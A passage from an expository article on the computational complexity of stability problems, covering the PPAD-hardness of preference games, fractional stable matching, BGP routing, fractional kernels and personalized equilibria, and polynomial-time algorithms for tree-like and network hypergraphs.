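With these gadgets, a preference game can simulate any Boolean circuit, including the one that defines a 3-D BROUWER problem. In this problem, a cube is cut into 2^(3n) small cubes, and the circuit assigns each small cube one of four displacements: a step forward along one of the three axes, or a step back along all three at once. On the outer faces of the large cube, the displacements point inwards. The task is to find a corner shared by eight small cubes that together have all four displacements. The four displacements sum to zero, so such a corner is a discrete version of a fixed point.

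In the preference game, the self-weights of three players represent the coordinates of a point. Comparison gadgets extract the binary digits of these coordinates, and other gadgets run copies of the circuit on the small cubes nearby. The game then adds the resulting displacements to copies of the coordinates and uses the sums as the same three players' self-weights. In equilibrium, each coordinate equals itself plus its total displacement, so the displacements must cancel. They can cancel only if all four kinds are present.

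Comparisons are unreliable for points very close to the boundary between small cubes, so the game runs the circuit at many nearby points and averages the results. The loop must also be able to reduce a coordinate. Kintali and colleagues describe a version that only adds to the coordinates, but sums are capped at 1, so that version also has an equilibrium at the corner where all three coordinates are 1, whether or not that corner is a solution. Subtracting the backward steps with DIFF removes this false equilibrium.

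### Why averaging two equilibria can fail

Many problems with infinitely many solutions are easy because the solutions form a convex set, in which every point between two solutions is another solution. The equilibria of a preference game don't always form a convex set. Kintali and colleagues give an example with seven players, who are x and three pairs: a1 and a2, b1 and b2, and c1 and c2. The members of each pair prefer each other to themselves, so their self-weights can be any two numbers that add up to 1. Player x has the preference list (a1, b1, c1, x).

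| | Self-weights of a1, b1, c1 | What x puts on a1, b1, c1 |
|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium | 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Another equilibrium | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Their average | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

In the average, b1 has room for another 1/4, so x would move 1/4 from c1 to b1. Every other mixture of the two equilibria fails for the same reason, so linear programming cannot describe the whole set of equilibria.

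We still found two equilibria in this example easily. Whole classes of preference games are easy too. If no chain of preferences leads back to its start, we can compute the self-weights one at a time, beginning with the players who rank themselves first. Games with mutual preferences are also easy, even though these preferences form loops. Preferences are mutual if, whenever one player ranks another above itself, the other also ranks the first above itself. We can go through the players in any order, choosing each player who has no such link to anyone already chosen and giving that player self-weight 1. Everyone else gets self-weight 0 and copies entirely from a chosen player. The hard games contain one-way loops that pass through a circuit, and an equilibrium is an input that the circuit returns unchanged.

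### Limiting the number of connections

The next step creates a group for every set of players who might copy from the same player, so the number of such players matters. A player's in-degree is the number of others who rank it above themselves, and its out-degree is the number of others it ranks above itself. In the gadgets, each player's out-degree is at most 2, but its in-degree can be large.

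COPY gadgets solve this problem. If many players rank X above themselves, we make a chain of copies, each taking its value from the one before. Each of those players then uses a different copy. X now has in-degree 1, and each copy has in-degree at most 2, one for the player that uses it and one for the next copy in the chain. The copies have out-degree 1, so in-degree and out-degree together never exceed 3 for any player. Kintali and colleagues also give a method for arbitrary preference games with long lists. It splits each list among several new players who handle a few names each. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even for preference games of degree 3.

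### From preference games to fractional stable matching

In a hypergraph, the vertices represent agents and the hyperedges represent groups they could form. Each agent ranks the hyperedges it belongs to. A fractional matching gives each hyperedge a non-negative weight, so that the weights of the hyperedges containing any given vertex sum to at most 1. A hyperedge's weight can be read as the share of time each member spends in that group. The matching is stable if every hyperedge contains an agent for whom the weights of the hyperedges it likes at least as much as that one sum to 1. This agent has no reason to give the group more time, because all its time already goes to groups it likes at least as much.

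Aharoni and Fleiner used Scarf's lemma to prove that a fractional stable matching always exists. In the three-player game of the first section, giving each pair weight 1/2 produces one. Player 2 ranks {1,2} last and spends all available time in {1,2} and {2,3}, so player 2 is the vertex that the stability condition requires for {1,2}. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

To express a preference game as a matching problem, Kintali and colleagues create two vertices, i and i*, for each player i. They then add a hyperedge {i*} and a hyperedge {i, i*} ∪ J for every set J of players who rank i above themselves, including the empty set. If at most d players rank i above themselves, there are at most 2^d such sets. With n players, the hypergraph has 2n vertices and at most n(2^d + 1) hyperedges. The number of hyperedges could be exponential without a limit on d, but with d = 2 it is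 at most 5n.

The total weight on hyperedges containing both i and i* represents i's self-weight. The part of this weight on hyperedges that also contain k represents the weight that k puts on i. This part cannot exceed the total, so the rule of the preference game holds. The vertex i* identifies the player the others copy. Without it, the hyperedge {1,2} could mean either that player 1 copies player 2 or the reverse.

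The agents' rankings follow the players' preference lists. Vertex k prefers i's hyperedges to j's if player k ranks i above j. If one of a player's hyperedges contains another, the vertices in both prefer the larger one. Vertex i* ranks {i*} last.

Any fractional stable matching now gives an equilibrium of the preference game. The proof has two parts:

1. *Each player's weights add up to 1.* Stability requires {k, k*} to have a vertex whose whole weight lies on hyperedges it likes at least as much. If that vertex is k, then k has a total weight of 1. If it is k*, all these hyperedges also contain k, so k again has a total weight of 1.
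2. *No player can improve.* Suppose k ranks i above itself but puts less weight on i than the rule allows. Then some hyperedge G with positive weight contains i and i* but not k. Adding k to G gives another hyperedge of i, and stability requires this larger hyperedge to have a vertex whose whole weight lies on hyperedges it likes at least as much. No member of G qualifies, because each has some weight on G, which it likes less. The vertex must be k, so k has no weight on anyone it ranks below i, including itself.

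The second part is why the hypergraph contains a hyperedge for every set J, since the argument only works if any one of these players can be added to any existing group.

The preference game thus reduces to fractional stable matching, which reduces to finding a dominating basis in Scarf's lemma. As Faenza and colleagues note, finding such a basis is therefore PPAD-complete even when the matrices come from a hypergraph matching problem.

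### From matching to a balanced game

The remaining step turns the agents into players of a cooperative game. Each hyperedge becomes a coalition with a single payoff vector, in which each member's payoff is the hyperedge's position in that member's ranking, counted from the bottom. As in the first section, an unlisted coalition can secure only 0 for each member, and the definition of V(N) makes the game balanced.

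An agent in a fractional matching may leave some time unused, but the weights at each player in a balanced collection must add up to exactly 1. Kintali and colleagues therefore give each vertex v a new partner, whose only hyperedge is a pair with v that is worth 0 to both. (They also write these partners as i*, but the partners are not the i* vertices of the previous step.) If v spends 0.7 of its time in the original hyperedges, it spends the other 0.3 with its partner.

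The partner then has 0.7 of its own time left over, which the proof leaves unassigned. The partner can spend it in its own one-player coalition. That coalition is not on the list, so it secures 0, which is all the partner gets anyway. The collection has to include these one-player coalitions, because otherwise a partner's weights could add up to 1 only if v spent all its time in the pair.

The same observation makes the partners unnecessary. If we count ranks from 1 instead of 0, every hyperedge is worth at least 1 to its members, and v can spend its spare time alone for a payoff of 0. We use this simpler version from here on.

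Given a stable point u of the game, linear programming finds a balanced collection whose coalitions can all attain u. We keep the weights on the hyperedges and discard the others, so no vertex has a total weight above 1. To show that the result is a stable matching, let e be any hyperedge. Since e does not block u, some member k gets at least as much in u as e offers, which is at least 1. Every coalition that contains k and has positive weight can attain u, so it also offers k at least as much as e does. Unlisted coalitions offer only 0, so none of these coalitions is unlisted. All of k's weight therefore lies on hyperedges that k likes at least as much as e, as stability requires.

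### One small game through the whole chain

The three bloggers who each prefer the next one are a convenient test case. Each player has in-degree 1, so the hypergraph has 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 hyperedges. The table lists player 1's three hyperedges. Adding 1 to each number, with 3 becoming 1, gives player 2's hyperedges, and repeating this gives player 3's.

| Coalition | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| {1*} | 1 to 1* |
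| {1, 1*} | 1 to player 1, 2 to 1* |
| {1, 1*, 3} | 2 to player 1, 3 to 1*, 3 to player 3 |

One stable point gives 2 to each of players 1, 2 and 3, and 1 to each of 1*, 2* and 3*. The trio {1, 1*, 3} cannot block it because player 1 already gets 2. The pair {1, 1*} would leave player 1 worse off, and player 1* would gain nothing by acting alone. The other six coalitions cannot block it either, for the same reasons.

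The coalitions that can attain this point are the three trios and each starred player alone. Each of players 1, 2 and 3 belongs to two trios, so the weights of any two trios must sum to 1, and each trio has weight 1/2. Each starred player alone has the remaining weight of 1/2. Since {1, 1*, 3} has weight 1/2, player 3 puts 1/2 on player 1, and player 1 puts 1/2 on itself. This is the equilibrium we found at the start.

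### What the hard games look like

The reduction produces small games. A preference game with n players and degree 3 becomes a game with 2n players and at most 5n coalitions. Each coalition has at most four members and only one payoff vector. Each player belongs to at most six coalitions, so the payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 6. A hard game with 1,000 players therefore lists at most 2,500 coalitions, out of roughly 10^301 that the players could form.

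The difficulty therefore comes from circular dependencies among the players' demands, not from the number or size of the coalitions, large numbers in the input, or recognising a blocking coalition. How much a player will accept from one group depends on what the player can get from other groups, which in turn depends on what those groups' members can get elsewhere.

Martínez Mori and Toriello describe the result of Kintali and colleagues as applying to games with an "exponential-sized representation". The phrase fits the format in general, because a game in which every coalition can do something useful needs a list that grows exponentially with the number of players. But the lists for the hard games grow only in proportion to the number of players, so a reader who applied the phrase to them might wrongly conclude that the problem becomes easy when only a few small coalitions can form.

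Finding a stable point is unlikely to be PPAD-hard for games whose lists are exponentially long in the number of players. Suppose a list of length L contains a fixed fraction of all possible coalitions. The number of players is then roughly the logarithm of L, and each player has at most L + 1 candidate payoffs, so trying every combination takes about L to the power log L steps. This is more than polynomial in L but far less than exponential. If the problem were PPAD-hard for such games, every problem in PPAD would have an algorithm almost this fast, and nobody knows of one. When the number of players is fixed, the number of combinations is polynomial in L, so the problem is in FP.

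Martínez Mori and Toriello study a different format, in which a coalition's resources and a common set of production constraints determine what it can do. This description can be short even when every coalition matters. They prove a stronger hardness result for balanced games in this format by reducing from an NP-complete matching problem.

The PPAD result also depends on which payoffs N can attain. In the hard games, N can attain only those that balancedness requires. If N could give every player the best payoff that any coalition offers, that outcome would be stable and easy to find. N may therefore need to attain considerably more than balancedness requires before finding a stable point becomes easy.

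## Which other stability problems are equally hard?

Kintali and colleagues proved that several other stability problems are PPAD-complete, and the hardness proofs all start from preference games. The one of these problems with the most obvious practical use concerns internet routing.

### Routes across the internet

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. To reach a distant destination, a network sends its traffic to a neighbour, which passes it on. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce its current routes to its neighbours, and it chooses the route it ranks highest among those available. A route through a neighbour is available only while that neighbour uses the rest of it.

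The stable paths problem models this system as a graph with one destination d, in which every other node ranks some of the paths from itself to d. A whole-route solution gives each node at most one path, and no node can switch to an available path it prefers. Kintali and colleagues report that Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong showed some instances have no whole-route solution. This could explain why engineers have seen internet routes oscillate. Oscillation adds overhead, causes packets to arrive out of order and makes faults hard to trace.

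Three networks are enough for an example:

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2–d | 1–d |
| 2 | 2–3–d | 2–d |
| 3 | 3–1–d | 3–d |

Each network's preferred route goes through the next network, and is available only if the next one goes direct. In a whole-route solution, each network would therefore go direct exactly when the next one does not. Direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

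Suppose network 1 goes through 2, while 2 and 3 go direct. Network 2 then switches to its preferred route through 3, which cuts off network 1's route and forces 1 to go direct. Now 3 can switch to its route through 1, which forces 2 to go direct. Network 1 then switches back to its route through 2, which forces 3 to go direct, and the cycle starts again.

Haxell and Wilfong removed this obstacle by letting each network divide its traffic among several paths. Let w_v(P) be the weight that node v puts on path P. A fractional stable solution satisfies three conditions:

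1. *Unity.* The weights that v puts on its paths sum to at most 1.
2. *Tree.* For any path S that starts at another node u, the weights that v puts on paths ending in S sum to at most w_u(S).
3. *Stability.* For every path Q on v's list, one of two things holds. Either v's weights sum to 1 and lie entirely on paths it likes at least as much as Q, or some shorter path S at the end of Q is full for v. "Full" means that the tree condition for S holds with equality and that v uses S only in paths it likes at least as much as Q.

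In the example, each network puts weight 1/2 on each of its two paths. Network 1 cannot put more on 1–2–d because network 2 puts only 1/2 on 2–d. Since its weights already sum to 1, putting more on 1–d would take weight from 1–2–d, which it prefers. The same holds for the other two networks. This is the only fractional stable solution, because the weight each network puts on its direct path must equal 1 minus the weight the next network puts on its own.

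The tree condition applies to each upstream network separately, so it does not represent the capacity of a cable. Ten networks could each send half their traffic through network 2 even though network 2 puts only 1/2 on its direct path.

Haxell and Wilfong proved that every instance has a fractional stable solution. They used Scarf's lemma to find solutions that break the tree condition by at most a small amount ε and then let ε shrink to zero. They left open how hard it is to compute a solution.

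In *Preference Games and Personalized Equilibria, with Applications to Fractional BGP*, Poplawski, Sundaram and colleagues (2008) proved that a fractional solution is stable exactly when every network, given the others' weights, puts as much weight as it can on its best path, then on its second best, and so on. A stable solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a routing game, in which networks deviate individually and not in coalitions.

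### Why routing is hard even with short routes

The three-network example is the game of the three bloggers in another form, and the same translation works for every preference game. Each player i becomes a network. Its direct path i–d carries the weight that i puts on itself, and the two-link path i–j–d carries the weight that i puts on j. The network lists only the paths through players whom i ranks above itself, in i's order, followed by the direct path.

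The tree condition now requires that i put no more weight on j than j puts on itself, which is the rule of the preference game. The direct path does not end in a shorter path, so stability requires each network's weights to sum to 1. The remaining stability conditions require that no player can move weight to a player it likes better. The fractional stable solutions are therefore exactly the equilibria of the preference game, and finding one is PPAD-hard. The problem remains PPAD-hard when no path has more than two links and no network lists more than three paths, because each player in the gadgets ranks at most two others above itself.

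Real networks often prefer shorter routes, so arbitrary rankings may seem unrealistic. The problem would be easy if all networks measured length by the same distances. Each network would take a shortest path, and the rest of that path would also be a shortest path for the next network. With a consistent rule for ties, each network's path would then continue along the path the next network chose.

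However, Kintali and colleagues proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard if every network ranks all possible paths from shortest to longest but uses its own distances. In the example, network 1 can assign length 1 to the links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to d, length 3 to its own direct link to d, and length 4 to every other link. Then 1–2–d has length 2, 1–d has length 3, and every other path has length at least 8. Network 1 never uses the longer paths because its direct link is always available. Network 2 assigns length 3 instead of 1 to the link from 2 to d. Because networks can assign different lengths to the same link, the distances can reproduce any ranking that the reduction needs.

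These distances violate the triangle inequality, since network 1's direct route is longer than a detour. If every network's distances obey the inequality and every link exists, each network can go direct. But the problem becomes PPAD-hard again when some links are missing. The proof replaces each direct link with a route through an extra node that only one network can enter, so that going direct is no longer automatically shortest.

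Kintali had devised a distributed algorithm for the problem. For any ε above 0, it converges to a solution that satisfies the unity and tree conditions exactly but may leave up to ε of a better path unused. He did not bound how long it takes to converge. A polynomial bound is unlikely, because Kintali and colleagues later proved that finding such approximate solutions is also PPAD-complete when ε has to shrink as the network grows.

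### Strong fractional kernels

A kernel of a directed graph is a set of vertices with no arrows between them, such that every vertex outside the set receives an arrow from a vertex inside it. In a marriage market, for example, each vertex can represent a possible couple. If two couples share a person, an arrow points from that person's preferred couple to the other. A kernel is then a stable matching, because nobody belongs to two chosen couples and every rejected couple includes someone who is in a chosen couple they like better.

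Some graphs have no kernel. If five vertices form a ring with all arrows pointing the same way round, a vertex must be in the kernel exactly when the one before it is not, and this cannot work around an odd ring. (The perfect graphs of the next section are a class in which whole-number kernels do exist, under a condition on the arrows.)

The fractional version gives each vertex a non-negative weight. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an arrow. In a strong fractional kernel, the weights in any clique sum to at most 1. Also, for every vertex v, the weights sum to exactly 1 in some clique whose members are each either v itself or a vertex that sends an arrow to v. Putting 1/2 on each vertex of the five-vertex ring satisfies both conditions.

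A ring of three vertices does not even have a fractional kernel. The whole ring is a clique, so its total weight is at most 1. But each vertex and the one before it must together have weight at least 1, so the total must be at least 1.5. Aharoni and Holzman used Scarf's lemma to prove that a strong fractional kernel exists whenever no clique contains a one-way ring of this kind.

Kintali and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete if the size of the largest clique is bounded by a constant. The bound matters because the matrices for Scarf's lemma need a row for every maximal clique, and a graph with large cliques can have exponentially many. Without the bound, they say, the problem may not belong to TFNP.

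The hardness proof again encodes a preference game. It creates a vertex (i, j) for the weight that player i puts on j. Each player's vertices form a clique, with arrows from more preferred vertices to less preferred ones, so the player's weights sum to at most 1. To enforce the rule about copying, the proof adds an extra vertex with an arrow from (j, j) and an arrow to (i, j). The kernel conditions force this extra vertex to have weight 1 minus the weight of (j, j). Because the extra vertex also forms a clique with (i, j), the weight of (i, j) cannot exceed that of (j, j).

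### Buying connections on a budget

In a bounded-budget connection game, each player is a node with a budget for buying links to other nodes, and wants a short route to a destination. The players might be computers building a network or people with limited time for making contacts. If they have to buy whole links, there may be no equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, as Poplawski and colleagues note.

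In the fractional version, nodes can buy part of a link, and the amount bought sets the link's capacity. A node's cost is the minimum cost of sending one unit of flow to the destination, using capacity bought by any node, plus a large penalty for any flow that cannot get through. The nodes are in equilibrium if none of them can reduce its cost by spending its budget differently. An equilibrium always exists, and Kintali and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete.

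The three networks can also play this game. Every link costs 1, every node has a budget of 1, and each node uses the distances described above. In equilibrium, each node spends half its budget on the link to the next node and half on its direct link, so the average length of its routes is 2.5. If node 1 spent everything on the link to node 2, only half its flow could continue along node 2's direct link. The other half would have to go through node 3, which is much longer than going direct.

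### Personalized equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently. If two players each choose heads half the time, each of the four combinations of heads and tails occurs a quarter of the time. In a personalized equilibrium, each player still chooses how much weight to put on each action, but may combine these actions with the other players' actions in whatever way gives that player the highest payoff. The only requirement is that each action appears in the combinations exactly as often as its player has chosen it.

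Kintali and colleagues give the example of two managers who supply each other's shops. One decides what share of the trousers will be striped, and the other decides what share of the shirts will be wool. Each shop receives the same mix, but its manager can assemble the outfits that sell best there.

Matching pennies shows how much personalized equilibria can differ from Nash equilibria. One player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, each wins half the time. In the personalized equilibrium, each player still puts 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, but the first pairs heads with heads and tails with tails, while the second pairs each side with its opposite, so both always win.

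Two-player personalized equilibria are easy to find. If we draw an arrow from each action to the other player's best response and follow the arrows, we eventually return to an action we have already visited. The actions from that first visit onward form a cycle, and each player puts equal weight on their own actions in it. Every action in the cycle can then be paired with the action it is a best response to, so neither player can do better. In matching pennies, the cycle contains all four actions.

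This method treats each of the opponent's actions separately. With two or more opponents, a player must also decide which of the opponents' actions to combine, and using an action in one combination leaves less of it for the others. Kintali and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for any fixed number of players, four or more. They begin with a game in which many small players each interact with at most three others. They then divide the small players into three groups so that no two in the same group interact, and give each group one large player who makes all its choices. A large player might put all its weight on the most profitable small player, so they add a fourth player whose actions make the other three weight their small players equally.

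The proof needs this fourth player, so it does not cover three-player games. Kintali and colleagues listed that case as open in 2009, and no answer seems to have been published since. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) gives a new proof, based on convex optimisation, that finding a personalized equilibrium is in PPAD. This puts the three-player case in PPAD too, but it could be PPAD-complete or solvable in polynomial time.

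The routing and budget problems also belong to PPAD, since both reduce to finding a personalized equilibrium. Kintali and colleagues had to prove that exact solutions can be written as fractions, which is not guaranteed for the games with curved boundaries. A personalized equilibrium satisfies a set of linear constraints, and for every shift of weight between combinations that would benefit a player, at least one of the weights to be reduced must already be 0. In a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium, the weights that can be 0 are already tiny, so they can be identified. Once they are fixed at 0, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in fractions.

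### Why the same difficulty keeps returning

Since all these problems are PPAD-complete, a fast method for fractional routing would also give a fast method for finding stable points of balanced games in the list format, even though routing involves no coalitions.

In both cases, however, agents rank options whose supply depends on what other agents choose. A network can send traffic through a neighbour only to the extent that the neighbour uses the rest of the route, and a member of a group can spend only as much time in it as the other members do. As in preference games, these dependencies can make a problem hard only if they form loops.

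The ring of three networks shows that a loop alone does not make a problem hard. Király and Pap (2012), in *Equilibria and fairness in linear service-providing markets*, study agents who provide services to one another, where a linear program describes each agent's possible strategies and costs. Finding an equilibrium for arbitrary service prices is PPAD-complete, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm for markets in which no two loops of providers and customers share an agent. The hard markets are therefore among those with overlapping loops, where one agent's choice has to meet the demands of several loops at once.

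## Which structures make a stable point easy to find?

Since finding a stable point is hard even with a few small groups, researchers have asked which patterns of overlap between groups allow a fast algorithm. Most of this work concerns the hypergraph version of the problem, in which agents rank the groups they could join. A whole-number stable matching is a fractional stable matching whose weights are all 0 or 1. It puts each agent in at most one group, and every rejected group has a member who prefers the group they are in. In some applications agents have capacities, so a university, for example, can belong to many groups at once.

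| Groups that can form | Each agent joins at most one | Agents have capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a two-sided market | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Any pairs | Polynomial time, with weights of 1/2 | Polynomial time, with weights of 1/2 |
| Any groups of up to three | PPAD-complete, with fractions | PPAD-complete, with fractions |
| Groups that are nested or disjoint | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
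| Connected parts of a tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Directed paths in a tree (network hypergraphs) | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Unimodular hypergraphs | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

### Two-sided markets

The oldest easy case is the marriage market, for which Gale and Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962. Suppose each employer has one job to fill. Each applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer keeps the best application so far and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. An employer's best application can only improve, so an employer who has rejected someone never wants that person back. The final matching is therefore stable. With k applicants and k employers, there are at most k² applications.

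Scarf's algorithm is also fast in these markets if it has a good rule for choosing which column to remove when several reach zero weight together. Faenza and colleagues devised a rule that admits the men one at a time, with all the women present from the start. Each round removes either a column that is lowest in a woman's row or the slack of the last man admitted. In the first case, the lowest entry in that row rises and the other women's stay the same. In the second, the men admitted so far have a stable matching with the women, and the next man enters. Every round therefore raises the sum of the women's lowest entries or admits another man, and neither change is ever reversed. With n people, the number of rounds grows no faster than n².

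### Groups of two and groups of three

A stable point is still easy to find when agents form only pairs and anyone can pair with anyone, although a whole-number solution may not exist. Tan showed that the agents can always be arranged in cycles so that each agent likes the next agent in the cycle at least as much as the previous one, and no two agents both prefer each other to their previous ones. A cycle of one is an agent who stays alone, and a cycle of two is a pair. Longer even cycles can be split into pairs. In an odd cycle of three or more, each agent spends half the time with each neighbour. The three-player game of the first section is a single cycle of three, so each pair has weight 1/2.

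All of Tan's stable partitions for a given problem have the same odd cycles, and a whole-number stable matching exists exactly when none of these cycles has three or more agents. *Unsolvability and Beyond in Many-to-Many Non-bipartite Stable Matching* (Glitzner and Manlove, 2025) extends Tan's cycles to agents with capacities and gives an algorithm whose number of steps grows at most as the cube of the number of agents.

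Finding a fractional stable matching is much harder when groups can have three members. Csáji proved in 2022 that the problem is PPAD-complete even when no group has more than three members. As *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* reports, Ishizuka and Kamiyama had proved in 2018 that it is PPAD-complete even when no agent belongs to more than three groups.

With pairs, the weights need only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Larger groups can force much finer fractions, for example through repeated use of the HALF gadget. But fractions are not the only source of difficulty, because the problem remains hard on unimodular hypergraphs even though whole-number solutions exist there. Whole-number solutions also exist on hypergraphs based on trees, where the problem is easy.

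### Groups that follow a tree

If the players are the nodes of a tree and each group that can form is a connected part of it, the resulting hypergraph always has a whole-number stable matching. For example, the players could be villages along a branching river, where any connected stretch of villages could share a waterworks. Biró, Csáji and Schlotter (2025), in *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs*, find such a matching with a short recursive algorithm.

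Any node can be the root. A group's top is its node nearest the root. Let f be a group whose top, t, is at least as far from the root as any other group's top. If several groups have t as their top, any of them can be f. Any group that overlaps f must contain t, because it can reach the rest of f only through t.

The algorithm sets aside f and all the groups that t likes less than f, then solves the smaller problem that remains. If the solution puts t in a group, t prefers that group to every group set aside, so none of those can block. If it leaves t alone, no chosen group overlaps f, so we can add f to the solution. Agent t then prefers f to the other groups set aside, so none of them can block. Each step removes at least one group, so the algorithm finishes quickly.

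This argument fails when agents have capacities. A stable solution may then not exist, and Biró and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard. But if any two groups are either nested or disjoint, like the teams, departments and divisions of a company, one can still find a stable solution by going through the groups from smallest to largest, adding each group that blocks the current matching and dropping the groups it displaces. If each agent can join only one group, the displaced groups lie inside the new one, so all their members gain. With capacities, some members may lose a good group, but a full agent's worst group never gets worse, so rejected groups cannot block later.

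These algorithms find a stable matching, but not necessarily a desirable one. Biró and colleagues prove that, even for nested groups, deciding whether a particular group appears in any stable matching is NP-complete.

In an arborescence hypergraph, the agents are the arcs of a tree instead of its nodes. All arcs point away from a root, and each group is a directed path. The recursive algorithm also covers these hypergraphs. Scarf's algorithm is fast on them with the pivot rule in *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs*, needing at most as many rounds as there are agents.

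### Network hypergraphs

Unlike these tree-shaped classes, network hypergraphs include all two-sided markets, because the arcs of their trees can point in any direction. To represent a marriage market, we draw a star with the men's arcs pointing towards the centre and the women's arcs pointing away from it. Each possible couple is then a directed path of two arcs.

Network hypergraphs have whole-number stable matchings because they are unimodular. A hypergraph is unimodular if its incidence matrix is totally unimodular, which means that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Scarf's algorithm gets its weights by solving linear equations in columns of this matrix. Each weight is a whole number divided by a determinant, which here is 1 or −1, so the weights are whole numbers. In the three-player game, the columns for the three pairs have determinant 2, which produces the weights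 of 1/2.

Chandrasekaran and Kalathur (August 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a stable matching in any network hypergraph in *Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs*. They translate the problem into finding a kernel, as in the marriage-market example of the previous section, but each vertex is now a group instead of a couple. Arrows again point away from the preferred group, and they run both ways between two groups if the agents they share disagree about which is better. The kernels are again exactly the stable matchings.

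The translation helps because directed paths in a tree all have an arc in common whenever every two of them share one. Any set of mutually overlapping groups therefore has a common member, and that member's favourite of these groups has an arrow to each of the others. The three-player game lacks this property, since every two of its three pairs share a player but no player belongs to all three. It is also not a network hypergraph, because the three players' arcs would have to meet at one node, where two of them would both point inwards or both outwards, and no directed path could contain those two.

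Chandrasekaran and Kalathur could then use an existing kernel algorithm, a connection they found in a conversation with ChatGPT. The idea behind the algorithm comes from *Directed paths on a tree*, where Durand de Gevigney, Meunier and colleagues (2009) observed that each node of the tree is a small two-sided market. Every path through the node pairs an incoming arc with an outgoing one, as a couple pairs a man with a woman. Their algorithm solves these markets one by one, but it assumes that agents who share two groups agree on which is better. In *Perfect graphs with polynomially computable kernels*, Pass-Lanneau, Igarashi and Meunier (2018) removed this assumption with a method for splitting a problem in two.

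To apply their method to a tree, choose a root and find an arc, as far from the root as possible, that has at least one whole group beyond it. Let a be the agent on this arc. All the groups beyond a pass through the node at the arc's far end, because otherwise we could have chosen an arc further out. Together with a's own groups, they form a two-sided market, which deferred acceptance can solve. The algorithm then takes three steps:

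1. Solve the market at the far end. If the solution contains one of a's groups, record that group, delete it from the market and solve again. Repeat until a solution contains none of a's groups.
2. Solve the rest of the tree in the same way, allowing a to join only the recorded groups.
3. If this solution contains a recorded group, combine it with the far-end solution that contained the same group. Otherwise, combine it with the last far-end solution.

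The result is stable because every one of a's groups that it leaves out has a member who gets something better. If the group was still in the market when we found the far-end solution we used, that solution gives the member something better. If we had already deleted the group, we had also recorded it, so it was available in the rest of the tree, and the solution there gives the member something better. Agent a's list shrinks in every round, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of a's groups.

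### Admissions that need two approvals

The kernel method requires that no two chosen groups share an agent, so it does not apply when agents have capacities. Biró and colleagues study an important such case, which they call University Dual Admission. Some Hungarian degree programmes combine university study with an internship at a company. A student needs a place from both the university and the programme, and the two may rank applicants differently. The university has a total capacity, and each of its programmes has a quota.

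This is a network hypergraph. Each application is a path of three arcs, from the student to the centre of the tree, then to the university, then to the programme. A stable assignment therefore always exists, even with capacities. But Biró and colleagues show that deferred acceptance can loop forever. One new applicant can displace two students, one because the university is full and another because the programme is full. This leaves a place empty, so a student whom the university rejected earlier may now be able to return, whereas rejections in an ordinary two-sided market are final.

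The problem is manageable if there are only a few universities. An algorithm can guess the lowest-ranked student each university will admit and remove everyone that university ranks lower. The universities' rankings then no longer matter, leaving a two-sided market between students and programmes. The number of combinations of guesses grows exponentially with the number of universities. If every university has one place, a form of deferred acceptance solves the problem.

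Biró and colleagues left the general case open. In November 2026, Csáji, who used Claude and ChatGPT to help explore possible constructions, proved that it is PPAD-complete. This holds even when no student applies to more than two programmes, each programme has one place and at most two applicants, and no university has more than nine places. The result also covers a class of job markets for couples, in which each student represents a couple and the university and programme represent the two partners' employers. Csáji extends the result to markets where the organiser may alter each capacity slightly.

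### Pure-Circuit

Csáji's proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced and proved PPAD-complete. The input is a circuit that may contain loops. The task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or undetermined so that every gate satisfies its rule. Two kinds of gate are enough:

- A NOR gate has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output is 1. If either input is 1, the output is 0. In all other cases, the output can have any value.
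- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs equal it. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

If nodes could only be 0 or 1, some circuits would have no solution, such as one with a loop that requires a node to equal its own opposite. The undetermined value fixes this, but if all gates were NOR gates, we could make every node undetermined. PURIFY gates rule out this trivial solution.

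The comparison gadget for preference games has a similar limitation, because its output can be a fraction when the inputs are close. A PURIFY gate works around this with two thresholds. As the input increases from 0 to 1, one output reaches 1 before the other rises above 0, so at least one output is always 0 or 1.

### How universities can act as gates

In Csáji's reduction, three students represent each node of the circuit. Each student's first choice is a "home" programme at the gate that produces the node, and their second choice is an "input" programme at the gate that reads it. The node's value is 0 if all three students are in the home programme, 1 if none are, and undetermined otherwise. Extra PURIFY gates copy values so that at most one gate reads each node.

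The university that takes a node as input ranks the node's students above everyone except other input students, and it has room for them all. No one else applies to their input programmes. Every student who is away from home therefore takes a place at the next gate, and the number of students who arrive there represents the node's value.

A PURIFY gate with input u and outputs v and w becomes a university with seven places. It has input programmes for u's three students and home programmes for the six students of v and w. Each of v1, v2, w1 and w2 also has a reserve, an extra student who applies only to that student's home programme. The programme prefers its own node student to the reserve, but the university prefers the reserve. The university ranks u's students highest, then the reserves, then w3, w2, w1, v3, v2 and v1.

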